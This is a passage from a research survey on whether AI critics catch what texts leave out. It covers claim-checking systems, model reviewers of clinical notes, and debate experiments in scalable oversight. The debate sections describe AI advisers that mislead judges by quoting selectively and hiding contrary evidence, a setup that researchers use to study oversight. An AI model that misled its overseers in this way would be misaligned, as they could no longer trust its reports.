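| LCV | 78.6 | 88.7 |
| LCV with plain links in place of the written facts | 75.7 | 86.0 |
| LCV without the news articles | 74.2 | 84.4 |

Removing the written facts lowered LCV's score by about three points, to roughly OmiGraph's level, so stating what is missing seems to help. Removing the articles lowered it by over four points, which again shows how much these systems depend on the evidence they find.

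LCV's lead over OmiGraph is less certain than the paper suggests. Li and colleagues could not rerun OmiGraph and took its scores from the earlier publication, so their significance test compares three runs of LCV with a single published figure. LCV's reported accuracy on the English items, 80.8%, is also inconsistent with its two F1 scores, which imply about 78.7%. The team did not release its code or the exact prompt, so others can't easily resolve the discrepancy.

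LCV's scores are not comparable with those of TRACER and RADAR either. Its test items are mostly posts of one or two sentences, labelled only "real" or "misinformation", with no category for half-truths. A better score could therefore come from catching either fabricated stories or misleading omissions. Li and colleagues report how well the final verdicts match these labels, but not whether the written facts were correct or material. The prompt calls for any fact missing from the sentence, however trivial, so the trained network has to learn which ones matter.

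LCV would probably also have failed on the Klitschko claim because of the seven-day window. The auction had taken place ten years earlier, and the accurate tribute that gave its date was a Facebook post, which a search of that week's mainstream news would not have covered.

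## Whether model reviewers notice facts missing from clinical notes

Systems that check political claims often fail because their search never finds the missing fact. A model reviewing a clinical note does not need to search, because the transcript of the consultation contains everything that could have gone into the note. But even with the full source, models often overlook what a text leaves out.

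### Deleted lines and inserted lines

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 examples were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. A simple program could solve them all by comparing the two versions line by line.

The best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2. It scored 95.4 on numbers and 87.3 on poems but only 30.9 on software changes, where no model scored above 40. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, so they may have trouble finding a single fact missing from a clinical note.

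To see whether omissions were the difficulty, the team ran three of the models on documents with lines inserted instead of deleted.

| Model | Poems, inserted | Poems, deleted | Software, inserted | Software, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.5 | 73.5 | 97.1 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.5 | 30.2 | 92.1 | 31.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.5 | 32.8 | 86.2 | 29.0 |

F1 was 57 points lower on average for deleted lines than for inserted ones. Some of that gap is probably because the inserted lines were about Harry Potter, so a model can spot them in a poem without comparing it with the original.

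Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause lies in attention, which a language model uses to draw on other parts of its input as it processes each word. Attention works by matching against "keys". Every word in the input has a key, but a deleted line has none, so the model has nothing to match. To test this explanation, the team put the placeholder "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Average F1 rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1 mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama. These gains fit the explanation but don't establish it, because a placeholder also shows where each gap is. A reviewer of a real note can't use placeholders, since anyone who could place them would already know what was missing.

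All these models date from 2025 or earlier. The AbsenceBench project website, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, lists 14 models and the same top score, so it doesn't show how well newer models would do.

### Notes with one fact removed

Clinical notes are harder to review than edited poems because a note condenses and rewords the conversation. The writer leaves out most of the transcript on purpose, so the reviewer has to find the one omission that matters.

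In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that review notes drafted by AI scribes, which listen to consultations and write them up. They cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of scribes' errors. The team works at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. They call the models "judges", but "reviewers" is clearer here because the models do a critic's job.

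The benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each pairing a sound note with a copy that has one planted flaw. The team removed a fact in 298 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202. The consultations were acted or invented, with no real patients.

Public collections pair such consultations with notes written by clinicians, and researchers often use those notes as the answer key. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The average was 10.7 per note in a British collection and 7.1 in an American one. One note recorded a doctor's "i think you've got a little contusion" as a definite diagnosis. A reviewer scored against these notes could lose points for correctly noticing a missing fact.

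The audit found every clinician's note materially deficient, but this may partly reflect how strict the audit was. Doctors leave details out deliberately, and the team acknowledges that its benchmark requires more than good clinical documentation does.

They therefore built the key from the transcripts. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing any note. Three checks then tested whether the transcript supported each fact, whether the fact was clinically important, and whether anything had come from outside the transcript. The team used the list to repair the clinician's note, which gave them the sound version, and then removed one fact. To test the listing step, they ran it on consultations whose authors had written down the facts beforehand, and it recovered 646 of 650.

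Removing a fact completely was difficult because about a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in the note. A panel of models from different developers checked that each fact was gone and that the note still read naturally. The panel accepted 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal, and the team discarded the rest. The team also deliberately built pairs in which part of the fact, or a full second mention of it, remains elsewhere in the note.

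Grading importance was harder still. Two models that graded the same details without written guidance agreed barely more often than chance (a kappa of 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair reached 0.66 with a written rubric. The benchmark used the lower grade where they still disagreed.

### Eight designs that miss omissions

The team tested eight reviewer designs, varying whether the reviewer checked accuracy alone or completeness too, gave a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and read the note once or eight times. They scored each design by how often the flawed note in a pair got a worse result than the sound one, counting ties as half. A reviewer that guessed would score 0.5.

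All eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. The last two columns of the table show what happens in practice, when the reviewer has one note and no twin to compare it with.

| Design | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Detection rate, omissions | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, yes or no, one reading | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
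| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, eight readings | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Accuracy and completeness, scored, eight readings | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The second design flags 42% of the notes that have an omission, but it also flags 32% of the sound ones, so it is less useful than the first figure suggests.

People also miss omissions, but apparently no more often than they miss other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions and roughly the same share of planted factual errors. That study used a different task, and Fox and colleagues did not test people themselves.

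All eight designs ran on one GPT model without reasoning before it answered, so the result may not hold for other reviewers. When the team tried two of the designs on a Gemini model, it was still much better at detecting added or altered content than omissions. But one of those designs detected about 20% of the omissions with a false alarm rate between 1% and 4%, which no design had achieved on the GPT model.

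### Remedies that mostly changed how often reviewers objected

Three changes each raised the paired score for omissions by about 0.05 or less: asking for completeness, using a score, and reading the note eight times. None of them produced a reviewer that caught a reasonable share of omissions and raised reasonably few false alarms.

Changing the wording did slightly better. Composo's commercial reviewer was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line lowered detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an explicit instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%, while the share of sound notes wrongly flagged stayed at 12.1%. This was the only wording change in the study that increased detection without increasing false alarms.

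More often, new instructions only make a reviewer more likely to object, much as critics asked to find fault with statistical claims did so with every valid one. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an audit of three commercial scribes in which the reviewer at first confirmed 9.3% of suspected errors. Changing only its instructions raised that share to 79.0%.

Fox and colleagues also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt based on the mistakes the prompt produces. One new prompt seemed to improve the notes used to select it, but the gain disappeared on notes the team had held back.

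Giving the model a reasoning budget helped more, raising an ordinary reviewer's paired score on the held-out notes from 0.57 to 0.67. It brought no measurable improvement with a carefully hand-written prompt that included eight worked examples. It also improved detection of added and altered content, so omissions remained the hardest errors to detect.

### Listing the facts and then checking each one

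The methods that worked replaced the question "Is anything missing?" with a series of specific questions, such as "Does the note record the clindamycin allergy?", that gave the model something definite to look for.

One method uses a pipeline of separate model calls. The first call lists about 39 facts from the transcript without access to the note. An audit then removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. The pipeline searches the note for each remaining fact, rechecks any that seem absent, and flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

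An experiment on the held-back notes separated the effect of having the list from the effect of checking each fact on it. An ordinary reviewer had a paired score of 0.57 on omissions. Giving it the pipeline's list but still asking for one overall score raised this to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which answers "present" or "absent" for every fact on a similar list, reached 0.79. The list therefore accounts for 0.06 of the 0.22 gain, and the separate answers account for the rest.

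The rule for turning those answers into a flag also matters. With 38 facts, one omission lowers the share covered by less than three percentage points. Sound notes averaged 95.3% coverage and flawed ones 92.9%, so a threshold on coverage separates them poorly. At a false-alarm rate of 2.1%, the best such threshold caught 7.6% of the flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6% using the same answers.

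Grading the facts limits how many sound notes the pipeline flags. When the team let missing "supporting" facts trigger a flag too, detection on the full benchmark rose to 59.0%, but the pipeline flagged 35.7% of sound notes. A cruder version that checked about 62 ungraded facts per consultation flagged almost every sound note, because no real note includes them all.

The other method uses a single call. One of GEPA's prompts tells the reviewer to list the transcript's facts and check each one, but the original test settings left the reviewer no room to do this. When the team ran the same prompt with a reasoning allowance, the reviewer gave nearly all sound notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the team flagged any note that scored lower.

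| | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all omissions | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Detection rate, critical omissions | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Paired score, added or altered content | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |
| What the reader receives | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation | A score below 10 |

The single call costs about a tenth as much as the pipeline, or about a third as much if several notes from one consultation share the pipeline's list. But the single call's detection and false-alarm rates come from a majority vote over three runs. If its listed price covers one run, as the price's description suggests, the vote costs about three times that price.

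Only the pipeline produces a critique in the usual sense, since a reader can't tell from a score of 9 what to add. The pipeline is poor at noticing fabrications because they remove nothing from the list, so anyone using it needs a separate check for false statements.

These gains also depend on the model. With Gemini, the pipeline detected 22.1% of omissions and an ordinary reviewer detected 16.5%, both at a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. A better model may therefore provide some of the benefit of the extra structure.

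### How many flags would be correct

Suppose that a clinic reviews 1,000 notes and 100 of them have an omission. At the benchmark's rates, the results would be as follows.

| Reviewer | Flawed notes flagged | Sound notes flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and completeness, yes or no, eight readings | 42 | 289 | 13% |
| Pipeline | 25 | 24 | 50% |
| Single call | 37 | 56 | 40% |

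The pipeline misses 75 of the 100 flawed notes. The single call misses 63, but it raises 32 more false alarms than the pipeline. If 300 of the notes were flawed instead of 100, about 80% of the pipeline's flags and 72% of the single call's would be correct.

The 50% figure is quite uncertain because the pipeline's false-alarm rate is based on three flags among 112 sound notes. The 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.9% to 7.6%. With 100 flawed notes, the share of flags that are correct could be from about 26% to 75%, even if the detection rate is exactly right.

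The single call saves about $400 in computing on the 1,000 notes, but the extra reading time could easily cost more than that. If a clinician needs one minute to check a named fact and ten to reread a whole note against its transcript, the pipeline's 49 flags take 49 minutes to check, and the single call's 93 take more than 15 hours. The $400 would not pay for that much of a doctor's time.

### What the physicians checked

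Fox, a physician and the lead author, reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary reviewer disagreed. He did not know which verdict came from which reviewer, and he agreed with the pipeline every time. In six of the ten, the pipeline had identified the fact that the team removed.

That result is encouraging, but it comes from only ten notes and one doctor, who designed the test. He also graded ten of the facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule. At first he called only one critical, but after a second look with the pipeline's grades in view, he called six critical. He considered all ten clinically material, so the flags point to facts that matter, though the label "critical" often overstates their importance.

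An independent clinician used the severity rubric to grade 12 findings from a companion audit of commercial scribes. She gave the same grade on nine and differed by one grade on the other three. Nobody outside the team has checked the reviewers' verdicts themselves.

Fox and colleagues note that their test may favour their own pipeline, because both start by listing facts from the transcript and use the same model to do it. They reply that the cruder checklist, which used different prompts and a different model to list the facts, ranked the pairs about as well. The pipeline's exact prompts therefore do not explain the result. The team says the main unresolved question is whether clinicians would recognise these omissions as failures of documentation. The team also chose both flagging rules after seeing some of the results, although each rule held up on further notes.

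### Facts that survive somewhere else in the note

Both methods fail to notice a deletion when the note still states the fact in full elsewhere. In one example, the examination section no longer records an important finding, but the doctor's impression still cites it. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind, and the single call flagged four, about as often as it flags sound notes.

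Arguably a reviewer should pass such a note, since the information is there and a doctor who reads the whole note will probably not be misled. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs in the full collection, the remaining mention is under a different heading, so a doctor who reads only the examination section could conclude that the examination was normal. Whether the omission is material depends on how people read notes, which the benchmark does not measure. Excluding these cases raises the pipeline's detection rate to about 31% and the single call's to about 44%.

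Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. That would catch a fact in the wrong section, but it might also flag notes that sensibly avoid repetition.

### Real notes from commercial scribes

The thresholds stopped working when the team applied them to notes that commercial scribes had written. The team took 261 of these notes from the companion audit, 87 with a verified omission and 174 that the audit had cleared.

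| Reviewer | Detection rate, benchmark | False-alarm rate, benchmark | Detection rate, real notes | False-alarm rate, real notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Real notes are incomplete in several places, whereas a benchmark note has one planted gap. The pipeline marked an average of 2.0 facts as missing per real note, compared with 1.1 per benchmark note. If 100 of 1,000 notes were flawed, only about 20% of the pipeline's flags and 18% of the single call's would be correct at these rates.

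After the team reset the single call's threshold on the real notes, the call detected 32.2% of the omissions with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%. The best ordinary reviewer, at its original threshold, detected 29.9% with a false-alarm rate of 9.8%. The single call therefore kept an advantage, mostly in raising fewer false alarms. The team did not reset the pipeline's rule, so it is unknown whether the pipeline can raise few enough false alarms on real notes. Its flags were fairly specific, however. It flagged 45 notes that had a verified omission, and it named the missing fact in 34 of them, according to an automatic comparison of the wording.

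Some of the false alarms may be real omissions that the audit did not count. When the team varied the audit's standard, the share of notes with a reportable omission ranged from 27.8% to 96.5%. A false-alarm rate for omissions therefore means little unless the reader knows which standard was used, and a clinic would have to choose its own standard before setting a threshold.

### Claim checking in reverse

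List-and-check review reverses claim checking by taking statements from the evidence and looking for each one in the text. Each check is as mechanical as in claim checking, but deciding which facts belong on the list and how much each matters takes critical judgment.

The pipeline makes those decisions before it reads the note. This prevents the note's emphasis from influencing the list, but the pipeline also can't react to what the note implies. That is a small problem in medicine, because a penicillin allergy matters whatever else the note contains. It is a larger problem for half-truths. The opening debt of 100 matters because the minister claimed a 15% cut. If the minister had announced only a new bond sale, the same figure would be background. A grader that had the treasury's accounts but not the speech couldn't determine whether the figure mattered.

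List-and-check therefore suits texts that have a bounded source and agreed expectations about what they should record. Most answers to open questions have neither. A list for a political claim would have to be drawn from retrieved evidence, so it would omit anything the search had missed.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had three models review chatbots' answers to medical questions without a source, then compared the verdicts with clinicians' judgements of what was missing. The reviewers' AUC, the chance of ranking a randomly chosen complete answer above a randomly chosen incomplete one, ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.5 is guesswork. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all the answers.

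One of their methods was a checklist. For 540 answers on pregnancy and young adults' mental health, a model wrote the checklist for each question, using similar questions as examples. AUC was 0.50 or 0.51 for all three models, which is about chance level. GPT-5 Mini marked nearly every answer as incomplete, and clinicians agreed on about a third of them, the same as the share of incomplete answers in the whole set.

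When clinicians wrote the criteria for another set of questions, AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.93. DeLucia and colleagues rightly set that result aside, because the verdicts treated as correct for those answers came from a model applying the same criteria. The result shows that models can apply good criteria consistently, but someone still has to write them.

Adding worked examples and telling the reviewer to look for gaps mostly made it flag more answers. The paper describes AUC as flat after this change, although Llama 3.3's AUC on the simplest scale rose from 0.53 to 0.63 on one of the two question sets.

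Even when a model reviewer and a clinician agreed that an answer was incomplete, they named the same main omission in only 24.6% of cases and had entirely different concerns in 30.2%. For a question about lifting weights in pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about dropping weights on the abdomen, while the model's critique listed missing warning signs and conditions such as pre-eclampsia. If a chatbot rewrote its answer to address that critique, the answer would be longer but still lack the clinician's warning. The percentages are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, one of the three models under test, classified the concerns as same or different, guided by a small number of hand-labelled examples.

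Better lists of criteria may help reviewers. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) builds a separate rubric for each medical case. A reviewer separated reference answers from slightly altered versions more reliably with such a rubric than without one, but still scored the reference answer higher in fewer than 40% of the pairs.

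## Debates in which the judge cannot see the source text

A model that has the full source can still overlook what a text leaves out. Between 2022 and 2024, several teams instead tested debates in which the judge cannot see the source. Two debaters read a long story and argue for opposite answers to a question about it, and the judge relies on the passages they choose to reveal. Each debater can mislead the judge by omitting passages, but the opponent can correct this by revealing them.

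*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a story about humans trapped on an alien ship. One answer says the ship wants to deliver them unharmed to its masters, which is correct, and the other says it wants to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters who are after them. The writer defending the bounty hunter answer quoted the ship's remark that its "masters will be displeased" if the humans arrive damaged, and suggested that these masters were bounty hunters. The opponent quoted the ship's explanation, from another passage, that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you". Both quotations are genuine, but a judge who saw only the first could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

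### The questions and the quotation tool

The stories come from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test built from passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. People who had read the whole passage wrote and checked the questions, and someone in a hurry can answer only half of them. The debates of 2023 and 2024 used hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly, and paired the correct answer with the most tempting wrong one. Because the stories are obscure science fiction, a judge can rarely guess the answer.

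Debaters could support their arguments with verified quotations. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used software that marked a quotation as verified only if its words matched the story exactly. The instructions told judges to trust only verified quotations. Without such a tool, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

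An exact match proves that the quoted words are in the story, but not that they mean what the debater claims. A quotation also can't prove that the story never mentions something, such as bounty hunters, although an opponent's failure to quote a mention suggests that there is none.

Other kinds of evidence are harder to verify. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) used a similar design for questions about images, with a judge who could not see them. It warns that an eloquent model could invent visual details and lead the judge to a false conclusion.

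### Judges with limited time to read, 2022

The first experiments only partly hid the story. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish and colleagues gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the story. Some workers also saw quotations that writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw the quotations and a written argument for each answer.

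Workers answered more accurately with the quotations, but adding the arguments did not help. About half the questions had a wrong answer that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers were right 68.0% of the time with the passage alone, 73.3% with quotations and 71.7% with quotations and arguments. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted and ignored the arguments.

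The arguments may have failed to help because they did not respond to each other. Parrish and colleagues therefore paid ten professional writers to write rebuttals, and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes with the passage for each decision. Judges who saw the arguments and rebuttals chose correctly 72.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for judges who saw only quotations, but the difference was not statistically significant. Penalising wrong answers more heavily made judges abstain more often, but the arguments still did not help.

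These results are weak evidence about debates in which the judge cannot see the source, because a judge who had the passage could search it for whatever a debater left out. They do suggest that well-chosen quotations may be as useful as a full debate when the reader can search the source.

### Human debaters, 2023

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the whole story from the judge. Of their 19 participants at New York University, 12 were students on its debate team. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per round, including up to 250 of quotation. In consultancy, a single adviser got twice as much space and argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judge could ask questions and decided when to stop.

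Judges received a score of

log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the probability that they gave the correct answer at the end and *t* is the number of times they asked to continue. A judge who gives the correct answer 90% after continuing twice scores about −0.25, while one who gives it only 10% scores about −3.42. The rule rewards honest estimates and discourages judges from prolonging a debate until they have seen most of the story.

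| Debaters | Procedure | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds | New quotation per round, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 |
| Human | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 |

Judges of human debates were right ten percentage points more often than judges of human consultancies, although they saw less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). The choice of passages seems to have mattered more than the amount of text. Consultancy judges scored −1.24 on average, worse than the −1 they would have earned by answering "50%" at the start and stopping.

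The ten-point difference is statistically significant, but only narrowly (*p* = 0.04). Michael and colleagues added consultancy months after they started collecting debates, and the group of participants changed over that time. They report partial checks for these differences.

Debate showed no benefit with GPT-4, partly because the model was poor at both debating and advising. It quoted much less than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations. As an adviser, it seldom misled judges, which left little for an opponent to correct in a debate. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 adviser argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human adviser did.

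### Model debaters, 2024

Khan and colleagues got better results from models by choosing the models' arguments more carefully. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each turn, and a model that could not see the story picked the most persuasive. Debates and consultancies both ran for three rounds with the same total word limit. In the main human test, 21 judges made 953 decisions on 47 questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | With the whole story |
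|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89%, estimated |
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Of the human figures, the 60% comes from a separate test with 24 questions, and the 89% is based on the accuracy of people who had read the passages for QuALITY. Still, the gap between debate and consultancy is the same size as in the 2023 experiment, and the statistical evidence for it is stronger. Human judges were no more accurate when they could ask the debaters questions, although this should have helped them get the passages they wanted.

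Khan and colleagues found that model judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. A persuasive consultant who defends the wrong answer faces no equally persuasive opponent. The debaters were models trained to be helpful and honest, and the researchers caution that the result may not hold for deceptive ones.

### What happens when nothing is hidden

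*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether these gains depended on hiding the text from the judge. The study used nine sets of questions, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the debater and four models as judges. Three sets had an article that only the debaters could read. In the other six, which covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

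When the article was hidden, debate beat both consultancy and answering without help for every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. But every judge, including Gemma 7B, did best when it could read the article. Debate in this form is therefore useful as a substitute for reading when the source is too long for the judge or the judge lacks the time. Texts of this length were too long for typical models in 2021, but current models can read them easily.

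When nothing was hidden, the results were mixed. On the text questions, compared with answering alone, debate helped GPT-3.5 (*p* = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma 7B. On the image questions, the difference was not significant. Comparing debate with direct answering has become more important in later work, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls it essential for separating the effect of a debate from what the judge already knew.

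Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is easy to beat because experimenters make the adviser argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, it was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article. Judges were then more accurate overall with a single adviser than with a debate, since they could do well by agreeing with an adviser that was usually right. But when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if there was an opponent. For a real assistant that is usually right, an opponent may expose some serious mistakes but also persuade the judge to reject some correct answers.

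### Missing evidence or bad reasoning

An opponent could help by supplying a passage that the other side left out, or by showing that the other side's argument doesn't follow from the passages already quoted. Only the first tests whether critics can repair omissions. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), which reuses the hidden-story design, focuses on the second. It argues that hiding the text forces the judge to rely on the quality of the arguments, which makes the result more sensitive to reasoning skill.

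The error analyses point more towards missing evidence. Khan and colleagues read every session in which a human judge chose wrongly. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of an adviser defending the wrong answer. These advisers quoted passages that seemed to support them and avoided those that would have proved them wrong. A judge who asked for contrary evidence and received none could not tell whether the adviser was hiding it or none existed. In the failed debates, the most common problem (67%) was that the debater defending the correct answer chose poor quotations.

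Michael and colleagues found a similar pattern. Hidden evidence contributed to 52% of failed consultancies, and the honest side's poor use of evidence contributed to 46% of failed debates. Each percentage is based on only about 25 failures, and both teams classified their own transcripts. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also interprets the 2023 consultancy errors as cases where the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

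Khan and colleagues also tested how quotations and arguments each affected the accuracy of model judges. The judges were most accurate when they saw only quotations, less accurate with both, and least accurate with only arguments. Adding arguments helped the side defending the wrong answer more than the side defending the correct one. The team did not run this test with people, but 13 of the 16 human judges who answered a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

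Three studies found no clear benefit from longer debates, which suggests that rebuttals did not cause most of the gain. When both sides write at the same time, they can respond to each other only after the first round. Khan's model judges did best after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant loss when they cut debates from three rounds to one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which used debaters trained to win, also found no difference between one turn and two.

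That study included a useful comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer and neither adviser responds to the other.

| What the judge reads | Accuracy on easier questions | Accuracy on harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Two advisers who do not respond to each other | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate | 82.5% | 65.7% |

On the easier questions, nearly all of the nine-point gain over a single adviser comes from hearing the second side. On the harder ones, hearing the second side accounts for 5.3 of the nine points, and the other 3.7 may come from the debaters answering each other.

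Debate probably also helps by exposing bad reasoning. Kenton and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy even when the judge had all the material, so an opponent must contribute something besides hidden passages. In about a quarter of the failed debates that Khan and colleagues read, the debater with the correct answer did not respond adequately to the other side. Overall, though, the results suggest that debate helps mainly by supplying missing evidence, at least for questions that a passage in the source can settle.

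*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together instead of debating. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's results by 6.3% on average but worsened those of two stronger judges by 3.7% and 2.8%. These figures come from only one pair of advisers. The paper's likely explanation for the difference is that a weak judge finds an agreed answer easier to check, while a stronger one can learn from the conflict.

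### Two fixed answers

In all the story debates, the judge chose between two answers and knew that one was correct. The question had already determined what was relevant. A passage about the ship's masters obviously mattered, because the answers disagreed about who they were. Someone reviewing a summary of the same story would have to notice that it omitted the masters' purpose, then decide whether a reader needed to know it.

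The format also gave each debater one of two competing answers to defend. A critic of a long answer often has no complete alternative to offer and can only object that something is missing. If nothing is missing, an honest critic should say so. That situation never arose in the story debates, because exactly one of the two answers was always wrong. The debates therefore don't measure how often critics wrongly call a complete text incomplete.

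Researchers ultimately want to use debate on longer texts. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael (2024) described the underlying problem as giving useful feedback on something like a long report about public policy or scientific experiments.

The closest work on summaries tests whether they are accurate, and an accurate summary can still be incomplete. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025) assigned models opening positions on whether a summary was faithful to its source, regardless of what the models would have concluded themselves. The models then argued over several rounds until they agreed. They found more errors when they started from a mix of positions.

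*MADRAG* (2026) used a debate to score essays. An advocate argued for an essay's merits, a sceptic replied, and a judge model gave the score. A single exchange worked best, and a second round sharply reduced agreement with the reference scores. When the judge read only the sceptic's case, agreement fell almost to zero, possibly because one-sided criticism led the judge to mark essays too low. A critic that points out omissions could have the same effect on a judge that hears no reply.

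As of October 2026, no published debate experiment appears to have asked a judge whether a long answer or summary was complete. Such an experiment would need some texts with known omissions, some texts known to be complete, and a critic free to say that nothing important was missing.

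## Debates on disputed claims before people with prior beliefs

The judges of the story debates had no prior opinions about the aliens in the stories, but people who read a claim about vaccines or a minister's record often do. Irving and colleagues worried that a true answer could lose if it contradicted what the judge already believed. Two later studies recorded people's beliefs, then had them judge factual claims that AI systems had argued about.

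### COVID-19 claims before mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) used 121 claims about COVID-19 that earlier researchers had checked against scientific articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The team selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 survey respondents. The sceptics believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work.

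Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as two debaters on opposite sides or as one consultant with a randomly assigned side, and the judge could ask questions between rounds. Debaters and consultants could cite web sources from a pool of accurate pages deliberately mixed with misinformation. Judges could not read the sources, so they learned less from a citation than judges in the story debates learned from verified quotations.

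| Judges | Procedure | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Judges were right ten percentage points more often after debates than after consultancies (*p* < 0.01). The paper emphasises that this advantage was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and only 4.7 for sceptics. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, while debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The sceptics' 4.7-point advantage could be chance (*p* = 0.2), and so could the difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.13 in the team's regression).

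Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. The team measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. The score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy.

The comparison between the two procedures has a weakness reported only in the paper's appendix. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the team then chose 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had practice and may also have weighed arguments more carefully. They knew little more about the claims, since their accuracy beforehand was only two points higher. The seven-point rise during the debates does not depend on this comparison, though it might be smaller for less careful readers.

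### What one-sided advice did to judges who were right

Splitting the consultancies by what the consultant argued for shows how much harm a one-sided case can do.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's side | Sessions | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

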